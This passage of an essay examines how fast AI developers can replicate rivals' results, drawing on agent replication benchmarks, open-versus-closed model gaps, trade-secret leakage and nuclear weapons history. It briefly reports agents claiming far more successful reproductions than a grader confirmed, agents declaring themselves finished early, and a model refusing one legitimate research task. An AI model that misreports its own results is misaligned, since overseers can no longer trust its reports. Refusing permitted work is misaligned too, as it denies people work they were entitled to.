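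The best agent in the main test, built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0 percent. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2 percent. Like most of the other agents, it often stopped early with a message that it had finished or was stuck. When the testers removed the option to stop early and told it to work in small steps, o1 scored 24.4 percent.

Doctoral students and graduates in machine learning, who were free to use AI assistants, attempted a few of the same papers, with three people per paper. On three papers, their best attempts averaged 41.4 percent of the credit after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6 percent for o1. The model was ahead at first but hardly improved after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day.

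These scores would probably have been lower if the testers hadn't obtained clarifications from each paper's authors and given them to everyone. Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, compared PaperBench's requirements with the text of the papers and found that the text fully specified only 45.4 percent of all requirements and 37.3 percent of those about code. Missing hyperparameters made up about a quarter of the gaps. Liu and colleagues call the missing material tacit knowledge, though much of it could have been written down.

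They also repackaged research into a fuller record, with complete settings and a history of failed attempts. Agents that used these records answered 93.7 percent of questions about the work correctly, compared with 72.4 percent for agents that had the paper and its code. Success at reproducing results rose much less, from 57.4 to 64.4 percent, so agents evidently also fail for reasons other than missing information.

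### How much a description helps

Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, tested which kind of description helps an agent most. They used a public contest to train a small GPT-2 model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. In about a year, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to under three, and the code for every record is public. In each of 19 tasks, the agent gets the program behind one record and has to match the next. Its score is the share of the speed-up that it recovers:

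(old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record).

If the old record is 10 minutes and the new one is 8, an agent that takes 9 minutes scores 50 percent.

The table gives average scores for OpenAI's o3-mini, which was generally the strongest of the four models when given hints. Each range covers the scores from five ways of organising the agent's search.

| Description of the improvement | Speed-up recovered |
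|---|---|
| None | under 20% |
| Pseudocode, an outline of the program's steps | 40–43% |
| Prose | 16–26% |
| A short imitation of a research paper | 12–25% |
| All three | 24–46% |

An outline of the steps helped o3-mini about twice as much as a prose description of the same change. This fits the view that an idea is of limited use without its details, but the pattern did not hold for every model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's best result with a single hint came from the imitation paper.

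One record relied on a software module released in August 2024, perhaps too late for o3-mini to have learned about it in training. Zhao and colleagues gave the agent a post that explained the module with examples, and its score on that record fell from 10 to 6 percent. At least in this case, reading about the module did not make up for any lack of earlier exposure to it.

Mistakes also accumulated when o3-mini had to build on its own earlier programs instead of the contestants'. It recovered about 60 percent of the first speed-up, 20 percent of the second and none of the third.

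### Harder tests and better agents

Agents have improved a great deal since then, and can now usually rerun released code that already works. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested them on a harder task, using 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference. For each paper, agents received whatever its authors had released and had to recover one result within a set tolerance.

| What the authors released | Share of 687 papers checked | Results recovered by the best agent |
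|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 33% | 41% |
| Code and data | 44% | 27% |
| Data only | 13% | 15% |

Only the last row tests replication from a description, because in the other two the agent could run the authors' code. Each row covers just 33 or 34 papers, so the difference between the first two could be due to chance.

Unsuccessful attempts used on average 29 percent of the chip time that Salunkhe and colleagues allowed, so a shortage of computing power does not explain the failures. The most common mistake, made in 63 of 400 runs, was to implement the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Agents that successfully rebuilt a method checked each part before devoting computing time to it. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) describes one remedy, a workspace that records the evidence for each target and checks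 whether the agent has met that target.

Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, so the best agents of 2026 would probably do better. Their tests cost about $12 per attempt and $66 per confirmed success, which is cheap enough for a developer to let an agent try many times. The developer would still need a way to recognise the successes, because the agents claimed 128 and the grader confirmed 73. In another 76 runs, the agent carried out the experiment faithfully but did not get the published number. Nobody had repeated those experiments by hand on the same machines, so the fault could lie with the agent, with chance or with the paper, which is the same problem Collins's physicists faced.

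UniPat AI's *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) is a similar test of stronger models in other sciences, covering 93 papers in fields such as photonics and chemistry. GPT-6 Astra scored 59 percent on average, but it passed 90 percent, the threshold for a full reproduction, on only 13 papers. Agents often built and ran a reasonable simulation, then failed to show that its output supported the paper's claim. A partly correct reproduction is of little use to someone rebuilding a large language model, because one wrong setting can ruin the run.

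*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) reports that agents built on models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 found recent papers harder to replicate than older ones, and papers on language models hardest of all. It suggests that this is because models have seen less text about recent work, and because recent experiments use more computation and are therefore harder to scale down. Both explanations apply to a newly announced leading AI result. If the first is right, agents can fill in common practices that a paper leaves out only after people have written about them, which may take years for a closed developer's methods.

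### Choosing the next experiment

An agent that doesn't know a detail has to find it by experiment, and poorly chosen experiments waste chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn, who had both worked on PaperBench, created *TasteVal* (2026) to measure how well models choose experiments. They wrote eight open-ended tasks on subjects such as selecting pretraining data, and kept the tasks secret so that models could not learn the solutions in advance. The model proposes experiments, a separate coding agent runs them, and the model interprets the results. The coding agent is the same in every run, and each run gets 40 hours of computation on one H100 chip.

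Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each task with the same coding agent and budget, and the best attempt became the standard for that task. If a model needs 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40, its compute multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, so it would need a little over 17 hours to match 40 hours of the best expert's experiments. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, and the estimate comes from seven tasks because the model refused one. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while an expert's cost $9,123, mostly salary. OpenAI's o1 had a multiplier of 0.07, about one thirty-third of Opus 5.5's, which suggests how dated the PaperBench scores are.

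The models have improved more in speed than in the quality of their final results. Their compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results, regardless of how much of the budget they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model classify 540 of the models' final submissions. It found no component that was new to the literature in these or in the experts' submissions, and most of the models' successful submissions combined known methods. This lack of novelty matters less for replication than for original research, because the agent only has to make an existing idea work.

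Models were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from noise. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single gain smaller than that variation. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. An agent like this might choose a data filter or learning rate that performed well only by chance.

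The tasks were also unusually tidy, because the model could get a quick and reliable score at any time. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four tasks, the multiplier of the older Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. An agent replicating a paper at least has a published score to aim for. But if the paper describes its test too loosely, as OpenAI's did for some of GPT-3's benchmarks, it is unclear exactly what that score measures.

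### Is research taste tacit?

Researchers call this skill taste, and most learn it by working with people who have it. *TastyBench*, an online essay, describes a tactical kind of taste, the ability to design good experiments and interpret ambiguous results. This is the kind a replicator needs, because the original researchers have already chosen the problem.

Some evidence suggests that researchers share judgements of this sort. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and asked experienced researchers which proposal in each pair was better. Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with the benchmark 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing. A rule that anyone could write down should produce much higher agreement, especially since Anthropic had looked for cases on which people agree.

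Part of taste does seem to consist of habits that people can describe. The experts in TasteVal measured the noise first and usually changed one thing at a time, and a supervisor could write down both rules. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while it waited for results, it began to write down predictions and the conditions under which it would abandon an experiment. Its efficiency rose by 38 percent, although this too could be chance. Polanyi might have replied that someone can know a rule without knowing when to apply it, and a list of good habits would not by itself make a beginner as skilled as the 24 experts.

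Whether taste is tacit may matter less once a model has it, because the skill can then spread without anyone putting it into words and without people working side by side. The Glasgow physicists needed visits from Moscow to learn how to hang a crystal. Opus 5.5 probably couldn't list everything that guides its choices any better than a person could, but Anthropic can run as many copies of it as its chips allow and sell access to them.

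### What agents already do at OpenAI

Benchmarks leave out much of the routine work in a laboratory. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often the company's own agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main figures. The estimated success rate for tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, and the rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded at an estimated 79 percent of tasks involving monitoring training runs, but 25 percent of those involving writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model.

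Agents can most immediately help a replicator by monitoring a training run day and night. Deciding what to do about a spike is harder than noticing it, however. Even the K2 team, which had automated its restarts, left an engineer to decide how far back to go.

The low rate for inference code may hold back work on reasoning models in particular, because reinforcement learning depends on inference software that is fast and rounds numbers in nearly the same way as the program that updates the model.

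An agent that succeeds at 46 percent of tasks saves a lot of time when a person is there to fix the other 54 percent. If a replication consisted of ten such tasks, each independent of the others, an agent working alone would complete all ten about once in 2,400 attempts. Real agents can notice some failures and try again, so this estimate is too pessimistic, but it helps explain why agents earn partial credit so much more often than they finish. OpenAI itself says that "humans are still central to AI development," as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

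### What more trials cannot supply

Agents make labour cheaper, but experiments still need chips. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours to find out which details of reinforcement learning matter. Even if Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3 carried over to work on that scale, which nobody has shown, an agent would still need about 174,000 chip-hours, or roughly $350,000 at two dollars per chip-hour. TasteVal's multiplier also applies to experiments run one after another on a single chip, while large laboratories run many at once.

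Some failures appear only in training runs that are too expensive to repeat. Marin's developers knew about QK-norm, which eventually fixed the spikes in their 32-billion-parameter model, but had left it out because earlier models were stable without it. Existing tests provide little evidence on whether an agent would have made a better decision, because none required agents to keep thousands of chips working together. Agents in PaperBench had one chip of modest power, those in TasteVal had one H100, and those in the speedrunning test had eight.

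Other information can't be recovered by experiment, however many experiments an agent runs. EleutherAI, for example, could not have found out this way which books were in GPT-3's training text. An agent can look for a substitute that works equally well, as Meta's researchers did for CLIP's dataset, and that is enough for most commercial purposes, but the agent needs raw data to select from. If a rival's model is good because it was trained on solutions that the rival paid experts to write, or on records of how millions of customers used its products, the agent can discover that such data would help but have no way to get it.

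### Who gains most

Developers with the best agents gain the most. If the recent trend in TasteVal continued, a company whose agents were six months behind would get only a quarter as much out of each hour of experiments. The quality of final results has risen more slowly, so the company's would be only about 25 percent lower. Companies that build leading models can also use them first and can afford to use them heavily. Udinmwen reports that some researchers' agents cost up to $23,000 a day. Smaller developers can rent strong agents too, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use the outputs to build competing models.

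An agent inside a leading laboratory can also search private code and the logs of failed runs, so it has to guess at far fewer details than an agent that starts from a published paper. Such records could save a good deal of money. Liu and colleagues analysed 24,008 agent runs on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, and found that failed runs accounted for 90 percent of the cost. On five open-ended tasks, notes on earlier failures helped agents make faster progress but sometimes kept a capable agent from trying something different.

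Agents may also reduce how much know-how stays tacit. Liu and colleagues point out that when researchers work through an agent, the session record captures their instructions, abandoned attempts and small tricks as text. Much of this used to exist only in people's memories, and the company lost it when they left. A company that keeps the records can pass the know-how on to new staff and new agents. It also has to decide whether to publish the records, and to guard against someone copying them.

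## How long withheld details and withheld ideas delay others

Developers can search for a rival's learning rate because they know it exists, but they won't know to look for an idea they haven't thought of, such as training a model on its own reasoning. This difference is relevant to the two remaining parts of the claim about secrecy: that details take other developers longer to rediscover than ideas do, and that details are easier to keep secret.

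### A simple model of the delay

Suppose a team has to test n settings, each test takes t days, and it has enough chips to run p tests at once. The search then takes about nt/p days. With 40 settings, two days per test and ten tests at a time, that is 8 days. The formula assumes the tests are independent. If the best value of each setting depends on the one before, the team has to run the tests in sequence, which takes 80 days, and extra chips help only if they make each test faster.

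Some mistakes appear only in the full-sized run. If there are f of these failures and each costs s days, the whole delay is

D = nt/p + fs.

Three failures of three weeks each add 63 days, for a total of 71 days if the tests run in parallel or 143 if they run one after another. In the 71-day case, buying enough chips to run all 40 tests at once would save only six days, because the failures cause nearly all the delay. These numbers are invented, but delays of this size do occur. BigScience took about five months to get from its failed trial to the start of its successful run, though it was also doing other work.

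When an idea is unknown, the delay is W + D, where W is the wait until someone thinks the idea worth trying and D is the time then spent finding the details. Suppose each of ten laboratories has a 10 percent chance of trying the idea in any given year. The chance that at least one of them tries it within a year is 65 percent. If the first to find the idea publishes it, all ten have it after about a year and a half on average, compared with the ten years each would wait on average if none of them published.

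In a post written with Anders, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research says that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla rule for model size before DeepMind published it. Other developers learned the rule only because DeepMind chose to publish it.

| Part of the delay | What shortens it |
|---|---|
| Number of tests (n) | Published settings, public code, or a colleague who knows which settings matter |
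| Time per test (t) | Smaller trial models and faster software |
| Tests at once (p) | More chips |
| Number of failures (f) | Records of other teams' failed runs |
| Length of each failure (s) | Constant monitoring and frequent saved copies |
| Wait for the idea (W) | An announcement, a product that shows it works, a new employee or a rumour |

In this model, a developer delays rivals at least as long by hiding an idea entirely as by announcing it and hiding the details, because rivals need the details in both cases. The details can account for most of the delay only if rivals already have the idea or can soon learn it from the product.

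### Replication lags side by side

The best-documented cases in AI are hard to compare, because each lag has other possible causes.

| Result and the match | Lag | Withheld | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, then a better model from another developer | 7 months | Details | The rival may have started before the paper appeared |
| GPT-3, then Meta's OPT | 23 months | Details | Shortage of chips and of interest |
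| CLIP's dataset, then Meta's reconstruction | Over 2 years | Details | The released CLIP model reduced the need |
| OpenAI's rule for model size, then DeepMind's correction | 26 months | The idea, for an unknown part of the time | Few people thought the rule needed checking |
| o1, then DeepSeek's R1 | 4 months | Details and part of the idea | DeepSeek was already working on reasoning |
| DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter result, then DAPO | 2 months | Details | A public base model and automatic marking made the search easy |

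When only details were missing, the delay ranged from two months to more than two years. The long delays occurred when few people were trying, so they are weak evidence of how hard the details were to find. ByteDance's team, which was trying hard, recovered 17 missing points in about two months.

DeepSeek matched o1 at least 14 months after OpenAI had the method. Shlegeris notes that OpenAI had it, under the name Q*, by November 2023, ten months before releasing o1. During those ten months, OpenAI disclosed neither the idea nor the details. Once OpenAI announced that reinforcement learning on written-out reasoning worked, DeepSeek took only four more months to match o1, even though OpenAI still withheld the details.

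This is the best evidence from AI that hiding an idea can cause a longer delay than hiding details, but it is a single case. DeepSeek published GRPO during those ten months, so it was not simply waiting for a hint. Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors also knew about the method, so the company may not have realized it had an advantage.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

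The leading companies have stopped publishing most of their advances, so developers of open-weight models have to work without them. The gap between the best open-weight and the best closed models is therefore a rough measure of how much withholding details and ideas delays others, though part of the gap comes from open-weight developers having fewer chips.

The research group Epoch AI measured how far the best open-weight model lagged behind the leading model on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it found the last date on which the leading model at the time was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model, meaning the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5 percent of resampled results. The lag averaged four months, compared with three from January 2023 to October 2025.

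A stricter test, which requires the open-weight model to score higher outright, gives a lag of six months. By that test, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 of April 2026 (151.6) had passed GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but not Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5).

Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Closed developers do not always release their best models. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones.

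Others have measured narrower abilities or used different methods. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared the same model with earlier American ones, and Barry examined its successor in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete half the time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a result for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. The newest figures are in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which counts the days that open-weight models took to reach earlier leading scores.

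| Source and date | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
| CAISI, 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
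| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

These figures show no clear trend. AISI's gap shrank from its earlier range of six to ten months, while Epoch AI's general gap grew by a month. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) instead sees the current equilibrium as one in which open models are perpetually catching up, and warns that a single number hides which abilities the models cover.

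### A forecast of divergence

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the gap would become much larger. In his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that algorithmic secrets could be worth 10 to 100 times as much computing power to the American laboratories that kept them. He estimated that efficiency was improving by a factor of about 3 a year, with further gains from new kinds of training, so a lead of a few years would be worth a factor of 10 or more.

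He thought open models were good in 2024 because companies had published nearly everything until a couple of years earlier. Since the leading laboratories had stopped doing so, he expected "far more divergence" between companies, between countries, and between open and closed models.

More than two years later, the measured gaps are still months long. If efficiency triples every year, a four-month lead is equivalent to having 1.4 times as much computing power. At the sixfold yearly rate estimated in a more recent study, it is equivalent to having 1.8 times as much. A lead would have to last about 25 months at the slower rate, or 15 at the faster one, to equal a tenfold increase in computing power.

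Epoch AI's estimates of training computation also show little sign of a tenfold advantage. Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, which scored 148.2 in January 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150.0 and may have taken 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, about eleven times as many, though Epoch AI labels that figure speculative. Still, if OpenAI had been ten times as efficient as its rivals, it would probably have used less computation than Moonshot for a similar score.

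Aschenbrenner expected divergence unless the laboratories leaked their secrets, and he thought their security was so poor that they probably would. If Chinese developers caught up through stolen methods, which is hard to rule out, the small gap is consistent with his argument. Distillation could also have narrowed the gap in scores while leaving a larger gap in methods, and unreleased models may be further ahead. He may therefore be right about what the secrets are worth, but they have not so far kept other developers' released models years behind.

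In May 2026, Shlegeris put insiders' advantage much lower, guessing that a job at a leading AI company would tell him as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. The company staff he asked had a similar median view. But he was measuring something different, because he counted only information that would help make AI go well and compared insiders with himself, a well-connected researcher who hears rumours and occasionally what seem to be leaks.

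Algorithms and architecture were the least important kind of inside information for Shlegeris's purpose. An engineer trying to match a rival's model would want those details, so the 2.5-month figure does not measure how long withholding them delays a competitor. Shlegeris expects the advantage to shrink in the near term because competition forces companies to release models quickly. It could grow again if one company got so far ahead that it no longer needed to release quickly.

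### Which secrets are easier to keep

Aschenbrenner thought that probably only dozens of people at a laboratory need the key implementation details of a breakthrough, though more need the basic idea. He also complained that thousands of people across the laboratories had access to the most important secrets. If each person who knows a secret has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance that it gets out that year is 3 percent when 30 people know it and 63 percent when 1,000 do.

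But he also wrote that many key secrets could be passed on in a short conversation. He argued that quantitative trading firms manage the same problem. People at these firms had told him that in an hour they could tell a competitor enough to wipe out their firm's advantage, yet the firms keep their edge. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because an AI company's rivals can buy access to its model and study how it behaves, while a trading firm does not sell its strategy to the public.

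Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Besides the length of an insight, it matters whether outsiders can infer it from the finished product. This is expert judgement, and RAND did not count actual leaks, but the two properties help to sort the secrets of model training:

| Secret | Length of the explanation | Can outsiders see it in the finished model? |
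|---|---|---|
| Reasoning at length before answering | A sentence | Yes |
| QK-norm | A sentence | Yes, if they can download the weights |
| The small constant in Adam | One number | No |
| A long series of data filters | Thousands of lines of code | Only indirectly |

Only the data filters are both hard to pass on and hard to see, and developers also withhold them most consistently. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. The third part of the claim is therefore more convincing for data preparation than for single settings, which an engineer can remember and use at her next job.

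Research on patents offers some indirect support. *Knowledge Spillovers of Products and Processes* (Davison, 2022) found that product patents receive more citations than process patents, and that later patents reuse more of the new wording in product patents. A training recipe is a process, so it may spread less than what a finished model reveals. But patents are public, so these results measure how much inventors build on disclosed work and can't show how well companies hide the rest.

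Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" at a 2025 Council on Foreign Relations event, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. Secrets that short would be very easy to leak. He was asking the US government for help against industrial espionage, which gave him a reason to stress their value. The figure is still plausible, because a change that saves 10 percent of a billion-dollar training budget is worth $100 million. The same change would save only $1 million for a developer with a $10 million budget.

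The value of a secret also doesn't show how long a rival would take to find it. Another company might work out the few lines in a week if they set a number that every team tunes, but it might take years if they contain a trick that nobody else has considered. Such a trick would count as an idea in the model of delay, even though it looks like a detail in the code.

### How fast industrial secrets leak

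The economist Edwin Mansfield published the first systematic study of such leaks in 1985, using data from 100 American firms. Rivals generally knew about a firm's development decisions within 12 to 18 months, and about the detailed nature and operation of a new product or process within about a year. Details therefore leaked at least as quickly as plans, which counts against the view that details are easier to keep secret. But buyers could take many of these products apart, which no one can do with a training run.

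Imitation still took considerable time when firms had the information. Mansfield, in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, describes data on 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. On average, an imitator needed 70 percent of the time and 65 percent of the money the innovator had spent. For 14 products no imitator had appeared yet, so the innovating firms supplied estimates. Imitation times varied widely. For about half of the products, the imitator needed either less than 40 percent or more than 100 percent of the innovator's time.

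For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original development. In a substantial share of these cases, the innovator's experience with related products had given it know-how that patents did not reveal and rivals could not easily get.

Suppose a firm spends three years developing a product, a rival learns the details a year later, and the rival then needs 70 percent as long to develop its own. The rival will be about three years behind, but it will have spent only one of those years waiting for information and the other two on research, testing and building a factory. Developing a language model doesn't require a pilot plant, which may be one reason AI developers catch up so much faster.

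Mansfield also asked firms how much patents had raised the cost of imitation, and the median estimate was 11 percent. Of the successful patented products, 60 percent had imitators within four years. A patent would have made two unpatented products cheaper to imitate, because the firm would have had to disclose information it was keeping secret.

### Copying the atomic bomb from documents

The early history of nuclear weapons comes close to an experiment in which a rival receives both the idea and the written details. MacKenzie describes it in *Knowing Machines*, in a chapter based on research with Graham Spinardi. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the bomb. Soviet scientists decided to copy it and had Stalin's full support, but they took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had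 taken to make the original.

Yuli Khariton, the project's leader, said Soviet scientists and engineers "had to do all the same calculations and experiments." But Fuchs's documents gave them the confidence to pursue fewer approaches in parallel. In the model's terms, Fuchs removed the wait for the idea and reduced the number of things to try, but the Soviet team still had to solve its own manufacturing problems, which proved the most troublesome part.

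Britain also set out to copy the American bomb, and it had experienced people as well as information. More than twenty members of a British mission had worked at Los Alamos, and some of them helped write a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the work. The copy still took five years, and the team changed the design. Its members had not worked on every part of the American project, and they often knew what a finished component should be like but not how to make it. France, which had no significant contact with earlier weapon designers, also needed about five years.

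MacKenzie and Spinardi expected this because people have to re-create tacit skills, and there is no reason in principle why that should be easier than creating them the first time. Copying a document, by contrast, is much faster than writing it. Even the founders of Los Alamos had underestimated the practical work. The first plan for the laboratory was for fewer than fifty people, but within three years it had a technical staff of about 3,000.

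Other causes contributed to the delays. The Soviet Union had to build a plutonium industry in a country devastated by war, and parts of the British state were reluctant to release skilled staff. MacKenzie also acknowledges that the first tests outside the United States all seem to have succeeded, which is evidence against the strongest view of tacit knowledge. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi add that their research does not rule out a faster route to a cruder weapon.

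The first two tests by Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, failed in 1953, even though its cleared staff could read everything Los Alamos had written down. Livermore had deliberately chosen a new design, which those documents didn't describe. AI developers are often in this position because they combine a published recipe with their own data, chips and architecture.

AI differs from weapons work in ways that should shorten the delay. Code can be copied exactly, including settings no one noticed. A test takes days, and a failed run leaves the team with a record of what went wrong. But AI teams need computing power much as weapons programs needed plutonium, and even a stolen recipe is of little use without it.

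### The delay that remains when nobody hides anything

Published knowledge spreads slowly too. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to trace how scientific papers spread through the US economy. The most common lag between firms was 3.3 years, compared with 4.8 years for technology in the same companies. Between universities, and between universities and firms, the lag averaged about three years. Secrecy cannot explain these lags, because the papers were already published. But the lags overstate how long it took to learn of a result, because they include the time the citing researchers needed to do and publish their own work.

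Western physicists took even longer to match the sapphire measurements made in Moscow, although the Russians were willing to help. In AI, loss spikes delayed Marin's developers even though the fix, QK-norm, was already public.

We can use the model to separate the delay that secrecy causes from the delay that would happen anyway. In the invented case where a rival runs its tests one at a time, it loses 143 days, 63 of them to three failures. If the original developer had published every setting and an honest account of its failed runs, the rival could have skipped the tests and avoided two of the failures. It would still have lost 21 days to the third, which came from a fault peculiar to its own machines, so secrecy caused 122 days of the delay. For a rival that could run ten tests at once, secrecy would cause 50 of the 71 days lost. The same secret therefore delays a company with many chips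 less than a company with few.

Ben Cottier guessed that EleutherAI would have finished GPT-NeoX-20B about two months sooner, with a range of one to six months, if OpenAI had published its GPT-3 training code beforehand. The group lost about four more weeks because it lacked a suitable dataset and the code to prepare one. It worked on the project for more than a year, mostly with part-time volunteers. Meta had more people and more experience, and Cottier guessed that OpenAI's code would have saved it two weeks, or six at most, of its 23-month lag behind GPT-3.
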